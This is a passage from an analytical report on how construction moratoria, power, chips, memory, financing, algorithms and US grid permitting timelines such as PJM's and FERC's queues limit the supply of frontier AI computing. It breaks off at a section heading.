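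A freeze on data-centre construction wouldn't stop developers from training new models. Suppose a developer has a million chips and needs 100,000 of them for three months to train its next model. It could still do so during a freeze, and data-centre owners could also put newer chips in their existing buildings. But if demand kept growing, the developer would have to choose between serving customers and doing research, and Anthropic favoured research when it made that choice in early 2026. A freeze could therefore reduce the public's access to AI long before it slowed the development of new models.

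A limit on training would have the opposite effect. If a developer needed permission for a run of that size, the government could stop it immediately, freeing the 100,000 chips to serve customers. Frontier AI supply might rise for a while, but the next model would arrive later.

The best argument for limiting construction is that it's easier to enforce than a limit on training. Inspectors can see a building, but they can't tell from outside whether its chips are training a model or answering customers. A construction limit also caps how large later training runs can become. For example, it would block 5 GW clusters, which nobody has built yet. It would do little to stop next year's model, but it would be more effective at slowing those of 2029.

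The AI Data Center Moratorium Act links the two groups' aims. According to WHYN's *Congressmen Call For Moratorium On Data Centers* (2026), it would halt construction until Congress sets federal rules for AI. Such rules might do nothing about electricity bills, and weak ones would end the halt without making the models any safer. On-site power could also divide the groups, because it may spare residents higher bills while making the air dirtier, but it makes the grid less useful as a means of control.

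### Displacement and unequal access

A developer refused in one town can apply in the next. The trackers' totals don't show how many cancelled projects reappeared elsewhere, so we don't know how much capacity opposition prevented and how much it only relocated. Some developers change their technology instead of their location. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, finds them turning to flexible operation and to alternatives they once thought too unwieldy.

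A project that moves away is a success for residents, but it achieves nothing for people who want to slow AI, and it may do harm if the chips end up where no regulator will ask about them. In the ten-country model, a one-year slowdown drops the United States from second place to fifth, which suggests that a national pause could also shift projects abroad. Only an agreement among the main host countries could prevent this, and no such agreement exists.

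Leicht objects that slower building keeps chips scarce and so makes access more unequal. This is a serious argument against a long national freeze. It is weaker against local refusals, which may only move the chips elsewhere, and against conditions on building, since Leicht's own access deals are such conditions. More chips also wouldn't guarantee fairer access, because a developer can keep them for research. If a model is too dangerous to release widely, safety advocates wouldn't count wider access to it as a benefit.

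### Whether a refusal acts faster than an approval

New York's pause took effect the day Hochul signed it, whereas an approved data centre still has to be built. The order does not affect existing sites, according to EC&M's *New York Imposes First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. AI users will therefore lose nothing until a blocked site would have opened. Stargate Abilene, a quick project, took 16 months to open its first building. If a project that quick had been ready to break ground in July 2026, users would feel its absence from about November 2027.

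A halt to grid connections can take effect sooner than a halt to permits, because it can apply to a building that is nearly finished. In the worst case, the owner has already bought the chips and has nowhere to run them. Only an order to cut power to a running site would reduce supply within hours, and none of the American moratoria includes one.

Refusals can take effect faster than approvals. A large project needs land, permits, power, equipment and chips, so an approval removes just one obstacle, while a single refusal can end the project at that site. A one-year pause can also delay a site by more than a year if the developer gives up its land or its place in the equipment queue.

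## Whether power, chips, money or algorithms limit supply

More electricity raises the supply of frontier AI only where chips would otherwise lack power. If chips, memory or money run out first, a new power line may change where the chips run but not how many there are. The limiting factor differs between countries, and it can change faster than a utility can add capacity.

### A test for the binding limit

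Economists call a limit binding when loosening it slightly would change the result. Power is binding if one more megawatt would let more chips run, but not if halls that already have power are standing empty until chips arrive.

Suppose a country's companies own a million chips, and each needs 2 kW of server power. With 1,800 MW for servers, only 900,000 chips can run, and each extra megawatt can power another 500. Once the companies have 2,000 MW, all their chips can run, so more power adds no computing capacity.

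Idle chips are the clearest sign that power limits supply, but power can also limit supply when no chips sit idle. A company that expects its grid connection in 2028 won't buy chips in 2026 just to store them, but it might have bought more chips if the connection had come sooner. If chip makers had already sold everything they could make, those purchases would only have taken chips from another buyer, leaving the world total unchanged. Power can therefore limit supply at a site, or across a whole country, without limiting it worldwide.

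### Where power binds and where chips do

American developers behave as if power is scarce. The owner of Colossus 2 put gas turbines across a state line, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that turbines get a site's first chips running a year sooner than a grid connection would. Few companies would go to this trouble if they could easily find data-centre space with power. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, measures how many AI agents a system can serve per megawatt because it considers available power a growing constraint on AI capacity.

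This is good evidence that power delays individual sites, but weaker evidence that it lowers total American computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States, so most chips have reached a country where their owners could hope to power them. The number of chips that companies have bought but can't yet run would settle the question, but they rarely publish it. Without that figure, faster grid connections look sure to help individual American projects but only likely to raise the country's total.

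In China, chips are scarcer than power, so building more power stations would do little to expand the supply of AI without more or better chips. Epoch AI expected American AI data centres to need 20–30 GW by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5% of American generating capacity but only 2.5% of China's, so the Chinese grid could carry the same load more easily. Yet China has received only about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's large site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's.

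The UAE also had energy to offer before it had chips, and it accepted political terms from Washington to get the chips. A host country in that position gains more from an export licence than from another gigawatt of power.

Power would stop Japan, France or the United Kingdom from matching the American buildout, because thirty gigawatts would take about 25% of generating capacity in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. But Epoch calculates that a single 3.3 GW campus would need only 2.5% of Japan's power, 5% of France's and 9% of Britain's. A government that wants one or two campuses of that size may have enough electricity nationally and still struggle to deliver it to one place. It would do better to strengthen the grid around a few chosen sites than to aim for more national generation.

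### Memory and packaging

Worldwide, the tightest limit on supply in late 2026 appears to be memory. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, treat HBM as the bottleneck in making AI hardware and use projected HBM shipments for 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many processors the industry can build. Even with this limit, they find that the computing produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models.

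Manufacturers then join each processor to its memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of packaging lines has the same effect as a shortage of memory, because an unpackaged processor can't be used. Rostoum's list of things for governments to change therefore includes both packaging and memory.

Memory also affects how much work each finished chip can do. A model keeps a working record of the conversation so far, and an agent that works for hours builds up a long record. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, explains that these records strain HBM capacity, so operators have to move some of them to slower memory or disks.

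Even if the supply of memory limits how many new chips can be made, more power can keep old chips running, because an owner short of power has to unplug them to make room for new ones. But the gain is small. World computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, and if it had grown at that rate for three years, chips more than three years old would provide less than 6% of the total.

Delays to new chips have a much larger effect. At the same growth rate, chips sold in the past three months make up about 21% of all capacity. If every new chip had to wait three months for a powered hall, the world would have about a fifth less computing in use, even with chip production unchanged. Li and Bye warn that construction and other obstacles could cause such delays. Energy policy can't raise the output of memory factories, but it can shorten the time between a chip's sale and its first use.

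### Growth in chip sales and agent capacity

Sales give the best measure of how quickly new chips are arriving. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), found that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next chips, Rubin, by July 2026.

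A single manufacturer can still increase the supply of chips quickly. Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped twice as much computing power in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 as in its second. Epoch AI estimates that it shipped roughly 800,000 chips in the third quarter, about 65% more than in the second, and that more powerful designs account for the rest of the gain. If those chips draw between 0.8 and 1.9 kW each, like the ones at New Carlisle and Colossus 2, the quarter's shipments need between 0.6 and 1.5 GW. At that rate, Broadcom's chips alone would need about as much power as one of today's largest campuses every three months.

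The need for power grows more slowly than computing, because newer chips do more per watt. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, according to Epoch AI. Computing per megawatt at the record sites has therefore risen about 1.4-fold a year. If efficiency improves at the same rate for chips in general, the power needed by each quarter's new chips grows about 1.75-fold a year, or threefold in two years. A grid that can barely keep up with chip deliveries today could fall well short by the time a new site opens.

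Capacity to run agents has grown faster still. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold over the year, while 8-bit compute, a measure of raw calculation with the short numbers that many models use, grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from newer chips, which run agents better than their raw speed suggests. Epoch AI expects the pace of growth to slow. The estimate counts every chip sold, whether or not it has power, so it shows what the hardware could do rather than what customers received.

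An owner can get part of this gain at an existing site by replacing old chips with new ones on the same grid connection. The building may need work first, because a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 processors draws over 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, and needs liquid cooling. Governments that want quick results could therefore speed up permits for refitting sites that already have power.

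### The lead-time argument

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in computing would slow because bigger projects take longer. A company can rent a few hundred chips in days, but if it needs millions it may have to wait for somebody to build a data centre, a power plant or even a chip factory.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
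| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The investment column shows how much computing a developer wants, not what the factory costs. Upgrading a factory takes about two years because the main equipment maker, ASML, needs 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines, and the factory then has to install them and raise its output of working chips. A new factory also needs a building and permits.

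Building a new factory takes four years longer than buying chips and requires an investment larger by a little over three factors of ten. Epoch AI rounds this to about one extra year for each tenfold increase in investment. Investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because they don't know whether it will earn back its cost. They fund one stage and wait to see what it earns before deciding on the next, so longer projects lengthen the wait at every stage.

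Epoch applied this to OpenAI, which then had more than $15 billion of computing and was increasing that about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, or around 2035 with longer lead times. Going from $15 billion to a trillion is less than two factors of ten, so one extra year per factor of ten would delay the date by less than two years. The five-year delay depends on delays accumulating from one round of investment to the next, so it is much less certain than the figures in the table.

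The paper's best guess is a year per tenfold increase, but a later passage estimates eight months and allows that it could be four. The paper also gives reasons the process could be faster: builders can start on permits before the money arrives, xAI finished Colossus 1 in 122 days, and investors might learn to predict a model's earnings from tests instead of waiting for customers.

Growth at the leading developers has sped up since then. You estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing is growing threefold a year, up from 2.2-fold in the lead-time essay, and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026. The rule would predict nearly two extra years of waiting for that increase of almost two factors of ten, but Anthropic got Colossus 1 in about a month.

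The table assumes that a developer can rent only about $30 million of computing before it has to buy, but Anthropic now rents billions of dollars' worth from SpaceX, which had already been through the lead times. Lead times still apply to the world total, because someone has to build the computing that developers rent. That total has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2024, which isn't enough to confirm or rule out a slowdown.

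Construction has been at least as fast as the table suggests. The first gigawatt sites took about 16 to 29 months from land clearing, not counting earlier planning, while the table gives two to three years for very large sites. Meta's Hyperion campus is ahead of its earlier schedule. In 2025 Epoch AI cited late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for a cluster of more than 1.5 GW there, but its *Trends in AI* (2026) expects the campus to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

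Faster permits and grid connections shorten the data-centre lead times in the table, but not the four or five years it takes to open an advanced chip factory. If chip demand outgrows today's factories, a government that has cut the wait for power to one year could still have data centres with power but too few chips to fill them.

### Whether the money will last

In August 2026 Epoch AI examined Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. But spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking is becoming hard to sustain. It reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%.

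In June, Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that by late October this spending had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. These companies can still borrow easily. A shortage of money would probably appear first among smaller builders such as Lambda, whose contract with Anthropic depends on securing a site.

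If spending on AI chips stopped growing, the computing power bought each year would still grow by about half annually, as long as chips' performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate. That rate has averaged about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The computing power of chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year, so spending must have grown about 1.7-fold a year. The improvement has come in bursts, though, as performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

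Cheaper electricity would do little for an owner who had run out of money, because electricity costs less than 5% of a site's revenue. Getting power sooner would help more, because the site would start earning earlier and the owner could put that money towards the next one. But if lenders came to doubt that AI would repay its costs, a shorter grid queue wouldn't persuade them to lend again.

### Algorithms as a source of supply

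Better algorithms can raise supply without new chips. Some let each chip answer more requests with the same model, and a developer can install them at every site it uses within weeks. Others make the next model more capable, but they may reduce the number of tasks the same chips can handle, because a stronger model may need more computing for each task.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress rather than more computing. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

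A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small for today's sites. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Epoch AI assumes that training uses 30% of that. Colossus 2, which is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, could finish the run in under three days if the work spread perfectly across the site. Developers evidently don't need 5 GW campuses to train models of this kind. They need most of their chips for experiments and customers, and they can spread much of that work over smaller sites that are easier to connect to the grid.

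*Trends in AI* gives nearly the opposite account, in which scale is the main driver of AI progress. It notes that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The accounts differ partly because Kaplan is writing about recent years. Kaplan also has access to internal data that outsiders lack, but only from one company, which may not be typical. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress, which would still leave a substantial share for computing and data.

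Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better algorithms themselves depend on computing, because researchers find them by running experiments on chips. Some algorithms also show their full benefit only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A developer without enough computing might never find out that the design was worth using.

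Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation for how labour and computing combine:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. With the same labour, 10% more research computing speeds up progress by about 4%, and doubling research computing speeds it up by 37%. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli argues that the main conclusion doesn't depend on them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli lowers that share to under half after accounting for the growth in Anthropic's research computing.

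METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data at Anthropic over the next 12 months, according to a summary by Globaia. METR's view changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If METR is right, a new power line would do little for Anthropic's research in 2027, although customers could still reach their usage limits.

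Over a longer period, energy policy does affect algorithms, because new sites add to the computing available for research. A campus that raised a developer's research computing by 10% would speed up its software progress by about 4%, and the improvements could then spread to every other site. The same equation is useful to people who want to slow AI, since it implies that halving research computing would cut the rate of progress by about 27%. Tadepalli thinks the importance of computing strengthens the case for rules that restrict its use in research.

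## How long energy and permitting policy takes to add capacity

After a government announces an energy policy, it may take years before the policy powers any additional chips. Officials have to write the rule, and opponents can challenge it in court. Grid engineers then study how each new power plant or data centre would affect the network. After that, utilities and developers have to buy transformers, build power lines and finish the site.

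The table gives a recent American example of each wait. Three come from PJM, the country's largest grid operator, which runs the network in Washington, DC, and 13 states, including Pennsylvania and Ohio.

| Part of the delay | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Making the rule | The Energy Department's 2025 request on large loads, up to the decision date PJM has asked for | About 17 months |
| Litigation | A challenge to PJM's 2022 reform of its plant queue | Ended in 2025 |
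| Grid study | A new plant in PJM | About two years, or one under PJM's proposal |
| Equipment | Large transformers | Two to four years |
| Construction | The first gigawatt sites, from land clearing | 16 to 29 months |

Adding up the time each step takes would exaggerate the delay, because many steps can overlap. But the rule has to come first, and few owners will spend much while regulators may still reject it.

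Lawsuits don't always delay a reform. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, approved PJM's queue reform in 2022, and an appeals court dismissed a challenge to it in 2025. PJM opened the first full study cycle under the new rules only in April 2026 (FERC, 2026). Until then it was processing earlier applications from power plants, which it would have had to do even without a lawsuit.

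### The queue for power plants

A new power plant changes how electricity flows through the lines around it, so the grid operator has to work out which lines need strengthening before the plant can connect. *Queued Up*, a regular survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the usual source for US waiting times, reports a typical wait of 61 months for projects built in 2025, compared with 22 months for those built in 2008.

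That 61-month period runs from a plant's request for a connection to the start of commercial operation, so it includes both the study of that request and construction. A plant that opened in 2025 after 61 months applied in about 2020, and one that applies now could wait for more or less time. The figure also leaves out projects whose developers gave up.

PJM studies plants in batches, and each batch goes through three rounds of analysis. Its April 2026 batch contains about 700 projects with more than 200 GW of capacity, and PJM expects to review them in one to two years, according to T&D World's *PJM fast tracks 700 energy projects into first reformed grid review*. That would be much faster than before. Negotiations over connection agreements for an earlier batch, mostly plants that applied before October 2021, aren't due to finish until 26 February 2027.

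The new batch is far larger than the 30 GW that PJM expects data centres to add to its peak demand between 2024 and 2030, but developers have usually abandoned most of the capacity they put into such queues. About 15% of this batch would have to open to provide 30 GW, and more if much of it were solar or wind, which can't run at full output on demand.

Handling projects in batches also means that missing a deadline can cause a long delay. Oklo, a nuclear developer, said its 750 MW project in Virginia would lose at least 18 months if it missed the current cycle. In September, FERC rejected Oklo's complaint seeking to reinstate the project (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*).

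PJM now has a faster route for plants that are nearly ready to build. It takes up to ten requests a year for two years, from plants of at least 250 MW that can be running within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). When PJM proposed the route, it expected to go from request to agreement in about ten months, according to Utility Dive.

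If PJM filled all 20 places with plants of the minimum size, the scheme would add 5 GW, a sixth of the expected data-centre growth. PJM planned to start on 31 July 2026. A plant that applied then would get its agreement around the end of May 2027 and, if the three years run from the application, would be producing power by mid-2029. Even the fast track would therefore take several months longer than building a gigawatt data centre.

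### The queue for data centres

A data-centre developer that wants power normally applies to the local utility rather than joining this queue. PJM has no connection queue for loads (PJM, 2026). The utility studies the request and builds the substation, then reports the expected demand to PJM, which includes it in its forecasts. Twelve utilities presented such requests in September 2026.

The 61 months are therefore the wait for power plants. Data-centre developers wait in a different queue, for which Lovely's average of four years is the closest equivalent. If either figure is quoted for the wrong queue, a government may speed up plant studies when data centres need substations, or build substations when they need more electricity generation.

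The two queues still affect each other, because a site with firm service needs both a connection and enough generation on the grid. If a utility can finish the substation in 2028 but the region won't have enough power plants until 2030, the site has to wait until 2030 unless it accepts interruptions or generates its own power. Finishing the plants a year earlier would let the site open in 2029, but finishing the substation earlier wouldn't help. If the dates were reversed, only finishing the substation earlier would help.

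Transformers often delay the substation. Lovely puts the wait for a large one at two to four years, so one ordered in December 2026 would arrive between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. A new rule on grid studies can't shorten that wait, though it can give an owner the confidence to order sooner.

Money is a smaller obstacle than time. In comments to FERC, Buckeye, an Ohio electricity supplier, linked roughly 10 GW of demand growth around northern Virginia, mostly from data centres, to about $12 billion of transmission investment. That is about $1.2 billion per gigawatt, or less than 3% of the typical cost of a data centre with a gigawatt of servers.

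Data centres cost so much that small fees do little to deter speculative requests. Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central United States, charges a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit for its main study of a large load. A 50 MW data centre, the smallest this process covers on high-voltage lines, would cost around $1.5 billion with its chips, so the deposit is less than 0.01% of the cost. FERC, however, thought such deposits would discourage speculation.

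Speculative requests also make it hard to judge how much power to buy. In January 2026 the board of PJM (2026) called for an emergency purchase of new supply to start immediately. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* that PJM planned to take offers from 30 September to 21 October, but postponed the auction after FERC approved only part of the plan. FERC was concerned about who would pay.

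By November the target had shrunk. Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, cites analysts at the bank Jefferies who thought the purchase could be as small as 630 MW, down from 6,800 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads. The delay was costly if the original forecasts were right, but it may have saved customers from paying for unneeded plants if the new ones are.

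### One federal request, by date

The Energy Department's attempt to speed up connections for large loads shows how long it takes to make a rule. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal for standard national procedures. The later dates in the table are plans.

| Date | Event | Months since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2025 | The Energy Department sends its proposal | 0 |
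| 16 April 2026 | FERC announces that it intends to act | 6 |
| 18 June 2026 | FERC orders grid operators to defend or change their rules | 8 |
| 14 August 2026 | FERC grants PJM a 90-day pause | 10 |
| 9 October 2026 | FERC rejects most of a separate PJM plan | 12 |
| 16 November 2026 | Grid operators file new rules | 13 |
| 16 March 2027 | Decision date PJM has asked for | 17 |
| Late 2027 | PJM's new process begins | About 25 |
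| 2029 | The first projects finish it | 38 to 50 |

In June, FERC opened a case on each regional grid operator under its authority (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load*, 2026) instead of writing one national rule. Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that this was less than the Trump administration wanted. Most of Texas has its own grid outside FERC's control, so a faster federal process wouldn't help the many projects planned there.

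FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) gave PJM and its transmission companies 60 days to respond. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new business customer of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts and not sharing its connection with a power plant. It found that PJM's rules appeared unlawful because they didn't cover four things:

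- how such a customer applies, what PJM studies, and how the site must behave once it is running;
- what the necessary grid upgrades cost and how to recover the money from the customer;
- services for customers that can reduce their demand when the grid is short;
- the terms for power plants built to serve a data centre on the same site or nearby.

FERC also told PJM to leave existing deals alone and to allow time for agreements that were nearly complete. The reform therefore won't disrupt projects under way, but they have little to gain from it. It is mainly for sites that haven't yet secured their power, which were already unlikely to open before about 2028.

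FERC (2026) extended the 60-day deadline to five months, moving it from 17 August to 16 November, after PJM and the transmission companies asked for time to consult the grid's other users. Some of the intended beneficiaries supported the extension, including a coalition of industrial customers and the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large companies that buy power.

In October, FERC rejected a different proposal, which grew out of the PJM board's decisions in January. It would have let new data centres connect without bringing new supply if they agreed to lose power first when the grid ran short, according to *Strike Two* (2026) in the gas-industry trade publication Marcellus Drilling News. FERC kept two small parts of the plan. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC rejected the rest because the plan intruded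 on the states' authority and might discriminate between customers.

FERC regulates interstate lines, while states regulate local utilities and most of the prices that customers pay. This division will be a problem for any federal attempt to speed up connections, because a federal rule on which customers a utility must cut off, or what it must charge them, could intrude on state authority. FERC has let each grid operator draft its own rules, which may reduce that risk, but regulators must now examine each set separately.

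Five grid operators filed reforms in November (Patel 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). Only PJM proposed a single one-year review of plants and loads. The others focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own generation, or making costs clearer (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). If an operator's answer isn't good enough, FERC can write the rule itself. David LaCerte, a FERC commissioner, called that a duty (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

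An earlier case suggests that the remaining steps could take years. In February 2025 FERC began examining PJM's rules for data centres that share a connection with a power plant. It found the rules unlawful that December and ordered new services, then settled some of their terms in June 2026. PJM (2026) told FERC that it could start taking applications once the terms were set. But the service that guarantees supply up to an agreed amount would not start until 1 June 2029, more than four years after the case began, because PJM would first have to buy generating capacity to back it.

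### PJM's plan to study plants and loads together

PJM's November proposal, Fast Energization, would begin with quick rounds of analysis that give plant developers and large customers early estimates of their connection costs. Those who continue would have to put up money and prove their readiness earlier than they do now. PJM would then study the remaining plants and large customers together, and states could see which upgrades the data centres had caused and bill them for those upgrades. PJM (2026) expects the process to take one year instead of two.

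Studying plants and loads together can avoid unnecessary work on the grid. If a 500 MW gas plant and a 500 MW data centre were one substation apart, served by a line with room for only 200 MW, separate studies would find that the line can't carry away the plant's output or bring in enough power for the data centre. A joint study would find that most of the electricity never needs to leave the area. The grid may still need some upgrades in case the plant breaks down, but they could be smaller if the data centre agreed to use less power when that happened.

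The first users would wait longer than the promised year. PJM has asked FERC for a decision within 120 days, by 16 March 2027. Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026) reports that the process wouldn't start until late 2027 and that the first batch wouldn't finish until 2029. That batch would therefore take between just over one year and just over two. Compared with the present two-year process, its members could save between nothing and most of a year.

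These dates suggest that the plan could first power a new data centre in 2029, if the site needed no large upgrades and its building was ready. A site that needed transformers would probably take longer. They would arrive between late 2029 and late 2031 if the owner ordered them on joining the process in late 2027, or between 2031 and 2033 if the owner waited for an agreement in 2029.

A reasonable guess is that the first large site will get firm service in 2030 or 2031, about five years after the Energy Department's request. Interim service that the grid operator could interrupt might let the site connect in 2029. New generation from the same batch would come later still. A gas plant takes at least three years to build, so one whose developer waited for the study to finish would open in 2032 or later.

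These estimates assume that FERC approves the plan on time, that PJM starts on schedule and that no court blocks it. After the October rejection, on-time approval is far from certain.

Some customers also think the joint study would slow connections for both power plants and customers, as Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, written for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association. Customers could well face delays, because a utility can now plan for a data centre without waiting for a batch of plants, but in a joint study the data centre might have to wait for all of them. If a large plant dropped out halfway through, engineers might have to redo the results for its neighbours. PJM hopes its earlier financial requirements will remove weak projects before that stage. Whether the combined queue is faster will probably depend on how well those requirements work,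 and nobody will know until the first batch has been through it.

### Federal land, permits and reactor restarts

In April 2025 the Energy Department listed 16 of its own sites as possible homes for AI data centres and aimed to have some operating by the end of 2027. That July it chose four for the first projects: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Even on this ambitious timetable, the sites would add no capacity until about 32 months after they were listed.

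In the same month, President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres and the energy projects that serve them. The order directed agencies to use more categorical exclusions from environmental review. The number of megawatts this adds is hard to measure, because a site that gets a quick permit might have received a slower one anyway. Getting a permit six months early also doesn't help a site open sooner if its transformer is still two years away.

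Restarting a closed nuclear reactor avoids most of the construction, and the plant already has transmission lines. Owners have set out to restart reactors at three American sites.

| Reactor | Size | Closed | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | About 800 MW | 2022 | Regulators returned it to operating status in August 2025 |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | 2019 | Announced September 2024, planned for 2027 |
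| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | 2020 | Announced October 2025, planned for early 2029 |

The three reactor restarts could together produce about 2.25 GW, enough for roughly 700,000 to 830,000 chips like those at Colossus 2. Not all of that power is meant for AI, because Palisades is contracted to supply rural electricity cooperatives. Microsoft and Google have contracts for power from the other two, which have planned lead times of around three years even though the reactors already exist. Very few other closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

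### Abilene and the EU's gigafactories

Supporters of faster permitting often contrast OpenAI's site in Abilene with the AI "gigafactories" planned by the European Union. One figure for Abilene is 147 MW energised in 13 months. Epoch AI records the first building as running 16 months after land clearing, with 103 MW of IT power. The power figures agree fairly well, since 103 MW of computing equipment needs about 144 MW including cooling and other overheads. The 13-month period probably ends when electricity reached the building and the first racks arrived, about three months before the chips were in regular use.

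Most of the campus, which has since passed a gigawatt, began operating during the 13 months between the Energy Secretary's request and the grid operators' filings.

The European Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025. It planned up to five, with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a €20 billion fund to help pay for them. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites in 16 countries. It had planned to open the formal competition by the end of 2025 but postponed it to 2026.

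Each gigafactory would hold about as many chips as two of Abilene's eight buildings. At Abilene's pace, a gigafactory that broke ground the day the Commission announced the programme would have had its first chips running in June 2026. One that broke ground at the end of 2026 would have its first chips running in about April 2028.

The comparison is a little unfair to Europe. Abilene is timed from when contractors cleared the land, after its developers had already found the site and a customer. Its first two buildings also used a substation that dated from 2022. The gigafactories are timed from a political announcement, before anyone had chosen a country or a site. A fairer count for Abilene would include the work before May 2024 and would be longer than 13 or 16 months.

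Much of the European delay also came before any builder needed a permit, because the Commission first had to design a competition, agree on public funding and change EU law. The 180-day permit limit that the think tank CFG proposes would help once a site was chosen, but it couldn't shorten the selection. France's four prepared sites near power stations are a better European comparison for Abilene, because a developer can start there with the power already arranged.

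### How growth shrinks a fixed addition

The industry keeps growing while a policy goes through these stages. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, it would double four times, growing about 16-fold, before a policy that takes three years added any capacity.

Suppose a government secures a site with enough power for 25% of the chips now sold each quarter. If the computing power sold per quarter grows 16-fold over three years and the site can hold only today's chips, it would then have room for about 1.6% of the computing power sold per quarter (25% ÷ 16).

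That calculation understates the effect of a measure that adds power, because the owner could install better chips by then. If efficiency keeps improving about 1.4-fold a year, as it has at the record sites, the power needed by each quarter's new chips grows about sixfold in three years rather than 16-fold. The next table uses an invented figure of 4 GW for the power needed by the chips sold this quarter, and assumes the measure adds 1 GW, enough for 25% of them.

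| Sales double every | Growth in computing sold over three years | Power for a quarter's chips in three years | Share that 1 GW could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 16-fold | 23 GW | 4% |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 12 GW | 9% |
| 18 months | 4-fold | 6 GW | 17% |

The result depends heavily on whether recent growth continues, and a shortage of memory or money could slow that growth. But in every row, the gigawatt matters less than it did when officials approved it.

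At the nine-month rate, a measure that takes four years instead of three has to add about 80% more megawatts to keep the same share. A smaller measure that arrives earlier can therefore be worth more than a larger one that arrives late, if there are chips to use the power.

### How slow measures affect later capacity

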